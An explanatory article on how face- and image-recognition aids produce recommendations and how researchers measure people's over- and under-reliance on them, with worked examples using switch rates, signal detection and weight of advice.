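# Image-recognition aids in human decisions: first answers, recommendations and final choices

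## What an image-recognition aid does and where the person comes in

An image-recognition aid is software that compares or classifies pictures and recommends an answer to a person, who then makes the final choice. Border officers use such aids to check travellers against their passports, and radiologists use them to look for disease in scans.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of face photographs each, with the faces on screen for two, five or ten seconds. In one trial, for example, a volunteer looks at two strangers' faces for five seconds. After the photographs vanish, the volunteer is asked whether they showed the same person or two different people, and gives a first answer, "probably same". The screen then shows that answer again with the system's recommendation, "Facial Recognition System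 says: different". The volunteer has been told in the instructions that the system is right on 92.3% of pairs, and must now submit a final answer without seeing the faces again.

"Probably same" is the volunteer's first answer, the new line is the aid's recommendation, and the answer the volunteer submits is the final choice. A volunteer who sticks with "same" overrides the recommendation. Whether that is wise depends partly on how the aid arrived at "different."

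### From two photographs to one number

Software finds the face in each image, aligns it and passes it to a neural network, a program with millions of internal settings tuned on a large collection of labelled photographs. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, which engineers call a template or an embedding. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports that the list usually contains 128 to 512 numbers. Training makes the lists for different photographs of one person more similar and the lists for different people less similar. No single number corresponds to the width of a nose or the position of the eyes, so nobody can tell from the lists why two faces came out alike.

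The next step compares two lists and returns one number, the similarity score. Developers choose their own formula. A common one takes the cosine of the angle between the lists *a* and *b*, if one thinks of them as arrows in a space of several hundred dimensions:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score s is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The aid outputs a match if s is at or above a threshold T, and a mismatch otherwise.

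The network in Hua and colleagues' experiment used a threshold of 0.4. Pairs of different people scored between −0.12 and 0.39 (average 0.15), and pairs of the same person scored between 0.42 and 0.84 (average 0.67), so the network got all 78 pairs right. That would have left the volunteers with no errors to catch, so the researchers reversed its answer on six pairs with scores near the threshold, three of different people and three of the same person. The simulated aid therefore combined real scores with six planted errors of the kind a real network would be most likely to make.

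The same scores illustrate how the choice of threshold affects errors. The three reversed pairs of the same person scored 0.42, 0.47 and 0.47, so with a threshold of 0.5 the network would reject at least those three, much as a gate might refuse a traveller with a genuine passport. If the threshold were 0.35, the network would accept at least two pairs of different people, which scored 0.39 and 0.35. With millions of pairs, the score ranges for same-person and different-person pairs overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly, and changing it reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

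The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition software, counts the two errors separately. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that score below it. NIST's Grother (2026) points out in *Face Recognition* that a system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy. Carragher and Hancock report that the border agency Frontex requires automated gates at European borders to make false acceptances on fewer than 0.1% of trials and false rejections on fewer than 5%. The limit on wrongful refusals is thus fifty times the limit on impostors let through.

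A similarity score is not a probability, so a score of 0.42 from the network above does not mean a 42% chance that the two faces belong to one person. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading any of these scores as the chance of a match.

A fixed threshold also does not protect everyone equally. In NIST's database-search tests, one algorithm produced false alarms for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for East European women. Part of that gap may be because the test database held more East Asian women (94,115) than East European women (27,994), which created more chances of a false match in the larger group.

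### Comparing, searching and classifying

Checking a traveller against a passport is a one-to-one comparison. The aid and the person compare the same two images to answer the same question, so the person can, in principle, check the aid's recommendation by eye.

A database search sets one image against many. The software compares the template of the searched face with every template in the database and returns a candidate list, highest scores first. This is harder than one-to-one comparison because the software must give a low score to every stranger in the database and not just to one. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search among 12 million strangers would turn up about twelve false matches. (That is a simple multiplication. It assumes that all 12 million resemble the searched person in age, sex and ethnicity, as the pairs in NIST's false-match tests do, so the real number would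 be lower.)

An airline that boards passengers by face sets a high threshold for a match and expects its staff to step in rarely. A police investigator may set no threshold at all, in which case the system returns a fixed number of the nearest faces, such as eight, whatever their scores. If the person in the picture is not in the database, all eight are wrong, and Grother puts the software's false alarm rate in that situation at 100%. The reviewer then has to reject every face, and reviewers of such lists make many errors. They also cannot catch the opposite error, in which the person is in the database but the list leaves out their face.

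In classification, the aid assigns a single image to a category, such as labeling a photograph of a skin lesion "benign" or "malignant". Its network has learned from images with known diagnoses and returns a score for each category. A threshold again turns the score into a recommendation. A higher threshold for "malignant" spares some patients a needless biopsy but misses more cancers. The doctor often cannot settle a disagreement with the aid by looking at the image more closely, because confirming the diagnosis takes a tissue sample or months of following the patient.

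### Why a person stays in the process

An officer supervises the electronic passport gates at an airport and takes over when a gate refuses a traveller or cannot process one. Carragher and Hancock say one reason for this supervision is that even very accurate systems make errors that are obvious to a human observer.

Database searches also leave some cases for a human to decide. NIST (2019) found that in at least 5% of images, the right person often came first on the list, but with a score too weak to tell true matches from false ones. Algorithms have improved a good deal since then, so the share is probably smaller today.

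Grother thinks people may do better than the software on faces they know well, on twins and siblings if the images are good enough, and in ruling out a match because a minor feature, such as a mole, appears in only one image. An investigator also knows things about the case that neither photograph shows. But human reviewers can fail to catch a false match. Police in Michigan arrested Robert Williams, and police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks, after face searches led to the wrong man.

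Ordinary reviewers are not very good at matching strangers' faces. Carragher and Hancock put typical error rates at about 10 to 20% with high-quality images taken in favourable conditions, and above 30% with images that vary as much as those in real casework. Hua and colleagues give a higher range for easier conditions, 20 to 30% on standard laboratory tests. Their own volunteers, who were given hard pairs and only seconds to look, got 34.7% of their first answers wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These are averages, and individuals differ enormously. Some do barely better than chance, some make almost no errors, and passport officers vary widely too.

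### How accurate the software is now

NIST's one-to-one evaluation, updated in March 2026, covers more than 350 algorithms. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a new entry from the company Iris ID ranked 112th on border-crossing photographs. It missed 1.08% of true matches with the threshold set at a false match rate of one in a million. For database search, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported in February 2023 that the best algorithm had reached 99.88% accuracy on mugshots in a test with 12 million faces.

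These figures are not directly comparable with the human ones. A person's 10 to 20% includes both misses and false matches, while the 1.08% counts only misses, at a threshold stricter than any person could hold to. The images also differ. Hua and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because their volunteers and network judged the same 78 pairs. The volunteers' first answers were right on 65.3% of the pairs and the network was right on all of them, but only the volunteers had to work from a five-second glimpse.

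Face recognition software is more accurate with good images, and most of the people in NIST's photographs posed for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports an error rate of about one in 1,000 in NIST's evaluations, depending on conditions, but much lower accuracy with surveillance images, where accuracy is also harder to measure. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of head angles, lighting, sharpness and so on within which face recognition should work. Outside that range, such as when a head turns away from the camera, the software misses more true matches and accepts more false ones. In one of his examples, a face of 32 by 24 pixels gets a high score when compared with a different person's face. An operator with a blurred still therefore cannot rely on a low score to show that the image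 is too poor to use.

Grother tested the range of images that algorithms can now match by searching for himself. He placed his 2004 portrait in a database with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. A photograph with his head turned a full 90 degrees still returned the portrait in first place with a high score, but another image put it outside the first 50 candidates. Age also affects accuracy. One algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when ten years had passed since a first photograph in their early teens. The age of the software matters too. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, but algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. Anyone who sets up a checking procedure therefore needs the error rate of the installed version on the kind of images it will receive.

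### Relying too much and too little

The volunteer who answered "probably same" and then read "different" could make either of two errors. If the pair is one of the three same-person pairs on which the researchers reversed the network's answer, switching to "different" means following a wrong recommendation, which is over-reliance. If it is an ordinary pair of different people with a score of 0.15, staying with "same" means rejecting a right recommendation, which is under-reliance. The screen looks the same in both cases, so it is hard for the volunteer to tell them apart. Carragher and Hancock trace the distinction between these errors to Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who in 1997 wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation.

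It is still possible to work out the better bet. Over the whole experiment the aid displayed "different" for 36 pairs of different people and 3 pairs of the same person, which makes the odds 12 to 1 that "different" is right. Against this stands the volunteer's own judgement. First answers at the "probably" level were right 63.2% of the time, or odds of about 1.7 to 1 in favour of "same". Dividing the one by the other leaves odds of roughly 7 to 1 for "different". (The sum assumes that volunteers are equally accurate on both kinds of pair, and no worse on the pairs that the aid gets wrong.)

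A volunteer who switches on every such trial will therefore be right in about seven of every eight and will over-rely on the aid in the other. Over-reliance can result from a sensible policy, and a checker who never over-relies may be ignoring the aid.

### When the person sees the recommendation

In one of three common arrangements, the person sees the aid's recommendation before responding and gives only one answer. Carragher and Hancock tested this in five experiments with simulated aids, which were right on between 54.8% and 97.6% of pairs of faces. Volunteers judged 84 pairs alone, and those in the aided groups then judged another 84 while seeing the aid's recommendation. An officer who takes over when a passport gate refuses a traveller is in much the same position, because the refusal is a recommendation.

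The person can commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation, as in the trial above, and then keep or revise it. This procedure requires two responses for every image, but it records what the person thought without help.

In the third arrangement, a checker works alone and sees the aid's recommendation only if they ask for it, which they do when an image seems doubtful. This depends on people knowing when they need help, but Carragher and Hancock report that people have only moderate insight into how good they are with faces.

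## How to measure reliance on a recommendation

To judge how well someone uses an aid, a tester needs to know whether the first answer, the recommendation and the final choice were each right for every image. That makes eight possible outcomes per image.

The table below lists them with counts from an invented example. A checker compares 200 pairs of face photographs and gives a first answer for each, either "same person" or "different people". The checker then sees the aid's recommendation, which is right on 180 pairs and wrong on 20, and makes a final choice.

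| First answer | Recommendation | Final choice | Outcome | Pairs (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | useful correction | 30 |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | 20 |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | 4 |
| right | wrong | right | justified override | 6 |
| right | right | right | shared right answer | 130 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | shared error | 10 |
| right | right | wrong | change away from a shared right answer | 0 |
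| wrong | wrong | right | change away from a shared error | 0 |

The first answers are right on 140 pairs (70%), the aid on 180 (90%) and the final choices on 166 (83%). The checker does better with the aid than alone, but would have done even better by copying its answer every time.

In the top four rows, which hold 60 pairs, the checker and the aid disagree at first. In the other rows they agree from the start, so nobody can tell from the final choice whether the recommendation mattered. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts only the disagreements, as does *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

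The rule counts only disagreements, so it leaves out the shared errors, which are 10 of the checker's 34 wrong final choices. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) call it "false confirmation" when a wrong recommendation reinforces a wrong first answer. They describe a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors used an aid to assess the risk of recurring ear infections, and false confirmation accounted for two thirds of all errors.

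Published studies use different names for these outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three naming schemes. The outcome in the top row is called "appropriate reliance" in one, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third, so a paper that reports over-reliance may be describing a good outcome.

Studies also differ in the denominator they use. The invented checker gave up a right answer for a wrong recommendation on four pairs, which is 2% of all pairs, 7% of the disagreements, or 40% of the disagreements in which the aid was wrong. Some researchers also count the ten shared errors as over-reliance, so that the checker followed 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations, or 70%. Anyone comparing two published rates of over-reliance needs to check the denominator of each.

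### Why agreement measures almost nothing

The checker's final choice matches the recommendation on 174 of the 200 pairs, or 87%. On 140 of those pairs, the checker had already chosen the same answer before the aid displayed anything. The 87% therefore overstates reliance, because the checker would have agreed with the aid on 70% of the pairs without seeing its recommendations.

A more skilled checker who is right on 96% of pairs and never looks at the recommendations will still match about 87% of them (0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.868), provided that the checker and the aid make their errors independently. We therefore can't tell from the 87% alone whether a person switched 34 times or never switched.

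How often a person agrees with an aid also doesn't determine how many final choices are right. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aid that is right 70% of the time and a person who follows 70% of its recommendations. All the final choices are right if the person overrides exactly the wrong recommendations, but only 40% are right if every override falls on a right one.

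In the invented example, the checker overrides 26 recommendations. If these included all 20 wrong recommendations, the final choices would be right on 194 pairs (97%). If all 26 overridden recommendations were right, the final choices would be right on 154 pairs (77%). Agreement with the recommendations is 87% in both cases.

### Switch rates and Schemmer's two measures

A better measure starts from the disagreements:

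switch rate = disagreements in which the person adopts the recommendation / all disagreements

The invented checker switches to the aid's answer in 34 of 60 disagreements, or 57%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the same formula and calls the result the "switch fraction". This number combines good and bad switches, so the tester should calculate it separately for when the aid is right and when it is wrong. The checker switches in 30 of the 50 disagreements where the aid is right (60%) and in 4 of the 10 where it is wrong (40%).

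The gap between how often people follow correct recommendations and how often they follow incorrect ones matters more than how high either rate is. If a new display raises both rates by ten points, people follow the aid more often but are no better at telling when to follow it. The overall accuracy of their final choices can still improve, because most aids are right more often than wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7%) and without (40.0%), and the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that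 explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues turn the two switch rates into a pair of scores that both rise as reliance improves:

relative AI reliance = useful corrections / (useful corrections + under-reliance)

relative self-reliance = justified overrides / (justified overrides + over-reliance)

Relative AI reliance is the switch rate when the aid is right. Relative self-reliance is 100% minus the switch rate when the aid is wrong. The invented checker scores 30/50 = 60% on the first and 6/10 = 60% on the second. A perfect checker would score 100% on both. The two scores of a checker who switches at random add up to about 100%, while the invented checker's add up to 120%.

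In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a recommendation from a real text classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked 16 reviews per person so that it was wrong on half of them. People who saw only the recommendation scored 29.59% on relative AI reliance and 71.87% on relative self-reliance.

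People switched answers at nearly the same rate whether the aid was right (29.6% of disagreements) or wrong (28.1%). These rates do not support the paper's interpretation of the 71.87% as a sign that people could often tell when the aid was wrong. People kept their right answers mainly because they seldom changed any answer.

Another group also saw which words had influenced the classifier, and scored 38.87% and 69.45%. Their switch rates were 38.9% and 30.6%, a gap of eight points, so the highlighted words may have helped a little. The rise in relative AI reliance was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05).

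Picking reviews so that the aid fails on half of them produces more disagreements in which the person was right at first and the aid was wrong. An accurate aid produces few of these, and the invented test has only ten among 200 pairs. With 4 switches in those 10, a 95% confidence interval for the switch rate runs from about 12% to 74%, which is too wide to tell a careless checker from a careful one. The drawback of adding errors is that people then work with a much worse aid than the one they would use on the job.

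### Sensitivity and criterion

Percentages of right answers have another weakness. Almost every traveller at a border is genuine, so an officer who answers "same" every time will be right almost every time and catch no impostors. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use for yes-or-no judgements, deals with this by separating sensitivity (d') from the criterion (c):

d' = z(H) − z(F)

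c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of same-person pairs that the person calls "same", and F is the share of different-person pairs that the person calls "same". The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The spreadsheet function for z is NORM.S.INV.

Suppose the invented test has 100 pairs of each kind, and the checker first answers "same" on 80 of the same-person pairs and 40 of the different-person pairs. This gives the 140 right answers (80 + 60). Since z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.40) = −0.25, d' is 1.09 and c is −0.29. A d' of 0 means the checker is guessing. c is negative when the checker leans towards "same" and positive when the checker leans towards "different".

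In the final choices, the checker answers "same" on 86 of the same-person pairs and 20 of the different-person pairs, which gives the 166 right answers. d' is 1.08 + 0.84 = 1.92, and c is −0.12. With the aid, the checker separates matches from mismatches better and leans less towards "same". If the aid makes ten errors of each kind, its own d' is 2.56 and its c is 0.

The formulas give no finite result when a share is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. To avoid this, researchers often add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before dividing.

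The formula for d' also works for switching if H is the switch rate when the aid is right and F is the switch rate when it is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues note that researchers have used signal detection theory to study how well people detect an aid's errors. The invented checker scores z(0.60) − z(0.40) = 0.51. The group averages from the hotel-review experiment give roughly 0.04 without the highlighted words and 0.23 with them, so both groups switched almost as often when the aid was wrong as when it was right.

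### Switching too seldom and switching on the wrong pairs

The invented checker over-relies on four pairs and under-relies on twenty. Those counts don't show whether this person should trust the aid more or choose better when to follow it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell. It defines over-reliance and under-reliance over the whole test instead of pair by pair, by comparing the person's switch rate with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's own answer and the recommendation.

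Their method compares four scores. For the invented example they are:

| Who makes the final choices | Right |
|---|---|
| The better of the aid alone and the checker alone | 90% |
| An ideal chooser | 95% |
| An ideal chooser limited to the checker's 34 switches | 87% |
| The actual checker | 83% |

The ideal chooser switches on all 50 disagreements in which the aid is right and on none of the ten in which it is wrong. This leaves only the ten shared errors and gives 190 right answers. An ideal chooser limited to 34 switches would switch only to right recommendations and finish with 174 right answers.

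The 8-point difference between 95% and 87% is the loss from mis-reliance, which here comes from switching too rarely. The 4-point difference between 87% and 83% is what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong pairs. To let readers compare experiments with different scoring, they divide each loss by the gap between the ideal chooser and the better of the two working alone, which is 5 points here. This gives 1.6 for mis-reliance loss and 0.8 for discrimination loss.

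Two thirds of this checker's loss therefore comes from switching too rarely. Telling the checker that the aid is right 90% of the time might fix that. If most of the loss were discrimination loss, knowing the aid's overall accuracy would help little, and the checker would need to learn which kinds of image the aid gets wrong.

Scoring 95% would require knowing which side was right in every disagreement, which no real person could know. Guo and colleagues treat a score of this kind as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and work out the best choice for each group. If all 60 disagreements in the invented test looked alike to the checker, switching every time would be best and would score 90%. Someone who switched at random in 34 of them would average 81.3%, so the checker's 83% shows only slight skill in choosing when to switch.

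Guo and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 experiment in which Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an aid about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made people rely on the aid too much. The reanalysis found that people followed the aid more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation assumes an ideal chooser with hindsight, which increases discrimination loss, but Guo and colleagues report that the grouped version led to the same conclusions.

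They also reanalysed a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan (2019). The aid in that experiment was so much more accurate than the people that even an ideal chooser would barely do better than someone who always followed it. Such a test can show whether people accept good advice, but it can show little about whether they can improve on it. Both experiments used text, so the size of each loss may differ for faces or scans.

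### Weight of advice

Switch rates suit choices between categories. When the answer is a number, such as the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, researchers measure how far the person moves:

weight of advice = (final choice − first answer) / (recommendation − first answer)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees a recommendation of 60% and submits 45% has moved 5 points out of a possible 20, for a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the aid and 1 means adopting its number. The weight exceeds 1 if the final number goes past the recommendation, and it is negative if the person moves away from it. It has no value when the first answer and the recommendation are equal, and it jumps about when they are close. (The appendix of Raees and Papangelis prints the fraction upside down, which would turn 0.25 into 4.)

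Rosbach and colleagues use a variant. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate tumour cell percentages in 20 tissue images, with a real aid that detected cells very accurately in about half of them. Their formula divides the distance between first and final estimate by that distance plus the distance between final estimate and recommendation:

|final − first| / (|final − recommendation| + |final − first|)

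This measure always lies between 0 and 1, and it equals the ordinary weight as long as the final estimate falls between the first estimate and the recommendation. But it doesn't distinguish moving toward the recommendation from moving away from it. The pathologist who moves from 40% to 45% scores 5/(15 + 5) = 0.25, and one who moves away from the recommendation, to 30%, scores 10/(30 + 10), which is also 0.25. A tester who wants to know whether people resist an aid should use the ordinary formula.

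Neither version uses the true value. If the sample contains 42% tumour cells, moving from 40% to 45% makes the estimate worse. The tester should also record how far the first and final estimates are from the true value, and separate cases where the recommendation was closer to the true value from cases where the first estimate was closer.

### When nobody records a first answer

Most laboratory experiments collect a first answer before showing the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis counted 20 of 22 experiments that did so. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), for example, 348 people made predictions about strangers' incomes, reoffending and dates, saw advice from real models that were 70% accurate, and then answered again. Hua and colleagues used the same order with faces. But many workplaces show the recommendation with the image, and people give only one answer.

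A tester can still work out part of the table from the aid's accuracy (90%), final agreement (87%) and final accuracy (83%). The invented checker followed 160 right recommendations and 14 wrong ones, and overrode 20 right ones and 6 wrong ones. But the 160 include 130 answers that the checker would have got right anyway and 30 that the aid corrected, and the 14 include ten errors that the checker would have made anyway and four that the aid caused. Without that split, nobody can calculate a switch rate, either of Schemmer's measures or a weight of advice. Schemmer and colleagues point out that the split also matters ethically, because an aid that leads a person to abandon a right answer differs from one that fails to correct a wrong answer.

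A control group can supply much of the missing information. Suppose equally skilled people judge the same 200 pairs without the aid and are right on 130 of the 180 pairs that the aid gets right and 10 of the 20 that it gets wrong. People with the aid are right on 160 of the 180 and 6 of the 20. The aid therefore adds 30 right answers out of a possible 50 and removes 4 out of a possible 10, which matches the earlier switch rates of 60% and 40%.

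This works only if the two groups are equally skilled, nobody abandons an answer that the aid supports, and seeing a recommendation early does not change how people look at the images. Even then, the rates are group averages, so they cannot identify an individual checker who accepts every recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues describe an alternative, a statistical model by Tejeda and colleagues (2022) that infers reliance without asking for a first answer. Tejeda's team tested it on people who classified everyday images.

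In a baseline block, the same people work without the aid before they get it. Carragher and Hancock used different face pairs in the two blocks, so they could measure each person's unaided accuracy but had no first answer to any aided pair. Rosbach and colleagues used the same 20 images twice, two weeks apart, so they could compare each aided estimate with the same expert's unaided estimate of that image. Of the 31 experts who completed the first round, 28 went on to the second.

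Showing people the same images twice introduces its own error, because their answers can change even without advice. If the aid gives an estimate of 60%, a pathologist who would have drifted from 40% to 45% anyway appears to have moved a quarter of the way toward it. To measure that drift, the tester can have some people judge the images twice without the aid and see how often their answers change.

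## When people keep or change their first answer

Psychologists who study advice call the sequence of first answer, recommendation and final choice a judge-advisor experiment. The judge is the person who answers, and the advisor can be another person or a program. The answer is often a number, such as how much a man in a photograph weighs, so that researchers can calculate a "weight of advice".

Judges usually move about a third of the way towards the advisor's number. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, put the typical weight at 30 to 35%, and compare it with the 50% that generally works best when the advice comes from one randomly chosen person. The 50% follows from a short calculation. If the judge's estimates have an error variance of s² and the advisor's a², and if the errors are independent and average out to zero, the weight that makes the final error smallest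 is:

best weight of advice = s² / (s² + a²)

This formula gives a weight of one half when the judge and the advisor are equally accurate. If the advisor's typical error is half the judge's, a² is a quarter of s² and the best weight on the advice is 0.8. So a judge who weights both estimates equally under-uses the advice when the advisor is more accurate. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on these experiments, also makes this point.

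In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people discounted advice relative to their own opinion, and called this habit egocentric discounting. They measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much people would pay for it in a fourth. People also formed a view of an advisor quickly, and the results suggest that an advisor loses a good reputation more easily than it gains one.

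One explanation for why people discount advice is that they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's (Yaniv et al., 2012). An image-recognition aid is an extreme case, since nobody can read its reasons from a list of 512 numbers. Another thesis chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, defends this habit because trusting too readily can have bad consequences outside the laboratory. That may explain why people discount advice in general, but it is a weaker justification when they know the advisor's error rate and it is lower than their own.

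### Aversion and appreciation

Researchers disagree about whether people discount a program more heavily than a person. The best-known evidence that they do is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. One group first saw 15 forecasts by a real statistical model, each followed by the true result. Another group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

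People who had seen the model perform chose it less often, even if they had seen it beat the human forecasts. This held in five studies of 206 to 1,036 people each, and the model was more accurate than the humans in all five. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, with people relying more on advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same advice (163 pounds, when the true weight was 164) and let them guess again. Some read that the number came from other people and some that it came from an algorithm. Both were true, because the number was an average of 415 earlier guesses. The weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with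 the human one. The gap was similar for predictions of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and of romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

The two findings are compatible. As Logg and colleagues point out, people in the earlier studies who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than their own judgment, and many later papers cite those studies as evidence of a general distrust that the studies did not show. Logg's team mostly compared one advisor with another, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between it and their own estimate. A weight of 0.45 is still far too low for a nearly perfect number.

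Someone who checks faces or scans with an aid is always choosing between the aid's judgment and their own, so people's preference for algorithms over other people is of limited help in predicting the choice. Such a person will probably discount the aid's recommendation, and discount it more after noticing the aid make an error.

### Two, five or ten seconds to look

A face comparison has only two possible answers, so a checker either keeps the first answer or switches, though they can become more or less sure of it. The experiment by Hua and colleagues, described at the start, is the most detailed study of how people make that choice with faces. Each volunteer judged 26 pairs at each viewing time and answered on a six-point scale, from "definitely same" through "guess" to "definitely different".

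The recommendations raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. The table breaks this down by viewing time. (The first answers are worked back from the published averages.)

| Viewing time | First answers right | Final choices right | Answers changed, share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

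The aid helped most when people had the least time. The gain at two seconds was significantly larger than the gain at ten, and the gain at five did not differ clearly from either. At every viewing time, people still did much worse than the simulated aid would have done alone (92.3%).

When the aid was wrong, volunteers' accuracy fell after they saw its recommendation. It fell by 44.4% of its starting level at a viewing time of two seconds, 45.3% at five and 31.1% at ten. These percentages roughly show how often volunteers who were right at first switched to the aid's wrong answer. The smaller fall at ten seconds may be due to chance, because the difference was not statistically significant and each volunteer saw only six of the aid's errors, two at each viewing time. All 129 volunteers saw the same six pairs, so the result may also partly reflect those particular faces.

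An earlier experiment by the same team used an easier face test and a large sample. Its results were in the predicted direction but not statistically significant, perhaps because people did so well unaided that the aid could improve their performance only slightly.

Because the volunteers could not look at the faces again, their final choices show how people weigh a recommendation against a remembered impression. People may switch answers at a different rate at a desk where both images stay in view.

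### How often people switched when they disagreed

Hua and colleagues also report how often people switched at each level of confidence, but as a share of all trials, including those on which the volunteer and the aid already agreed. "Definitely" answers, for instance, changed on only 6.7% of trials, which makes confident people seem very unlikely to switch. The published figures are enough to estimate how many trials involved a disagreement, and from that how often people switched when the aid disagreed with them.

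The volunteers saw 774 wrong recommendations (129 × 6) and changed their answers to match 138 of them. Averaged over the three viewing times, these changes lowered accuracy by about 40% of its starting level. About 345 of the 774 first answers (45%) must therefore have been right, and about 429 wrong.

Over the whole experiment, 34.7% of the 10,062 first answers were wrong, or about 3,492. The aid was also wrong in 429 of these cases and right in the other 3,063 or so. People switched to the aid's correct answer in 1,513 of those, or about 49%. When the aid was wrong and their first answer was right, they switched in 138 of 345 cases, or 40%.

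The counts of switched answers closely match the published 13.6-point rise in accuracy. If 1,513 switches changed a wrong answer to a right one and 138 did the reverse, the net gain is 1,375 right answers, or 13.7% of all trials.

The next table does the same for each level of confidence, on pairs where the aid was right.

| First answer | Trials | Switches | Published rate (all trials) | Estimated disagreements | Estimated switch rate |
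|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "guess" | 2,368 | 705 | 30% | 989 | 71% |
| "probably" | 3,703 | 594 | 16% | 1,301 | 46% |
| "definitely" | 3,217 | 214 | 6.7% | 774 | 28% |

This assumes that first answers on the aid's six error pairs were right 45% of the time at every level of confidence. The 28% would rise only to 29% if "definitely" answers were right on 30% of those pairs, and fall only to 26% if they were right on 60%.

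For wrong recommendations, the same assumption gives switch rates of about 74%, 35% and 15%, but these figures depend heavily on it. If they are accurate, people who were guessing followed wrong recommendations as readily as right ones, and only people who were surer of their first answer showed any ability to tell the two apart. Across all confidence levels, the gap between the switch rates for right recommendations (49%) and wrong ones (40%) is small. It corresponds to a d' for switching of about 0.24, close to that of the better of the two groups in the hotel-review experiment.

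After this correction, there is little sign that a shorter viewing time made people more likely to switch in a given disagreement. If first answers were right on 45% of the aid's error pairs at each viewing time, people switched in about 49% of disagreements at two seconds, 50% at five and 47% at ten. The paper's title says that time pressure increases reliance, and people did change more answers when they had less time. But they also made more errors at first, which gave them more disagreements with an accurate aid, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge.

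By the same counts, an average volunteer finished with about 16 wrong answers out of 78. On 12 of these pairs the volunteer had rejected a correct recommendation, on 3 the volunteer and the aid had made the same error from the start, and on 1 the volunteer had switched to the aid's wrong answer. Relying too little on the aid caused far more errors than relying on it too much, although every volunteer knew how accurate it was.

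### When to keep the first answer

Let p be the chance that the first answer is right and q the chance that the recommendation is right. With only two possible answers, a disagreement means that exactly one of them is right. If the person and the aid make their errors independently, the two cases have these probabilities:

first answer right, recommendation wrong: p(1 − q) = p − pq

recommendation right, first answer wrong: q(1 − p) = q − pq

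The term pq appears in both, so the first is larger only if p is larger than q. People therefore get the most right answers if they keep their first answer only when they are more likely than the aid to be right. Feeling fairly sure, or being right more than half the time, is not enough reason to override an aid that is right even more often.

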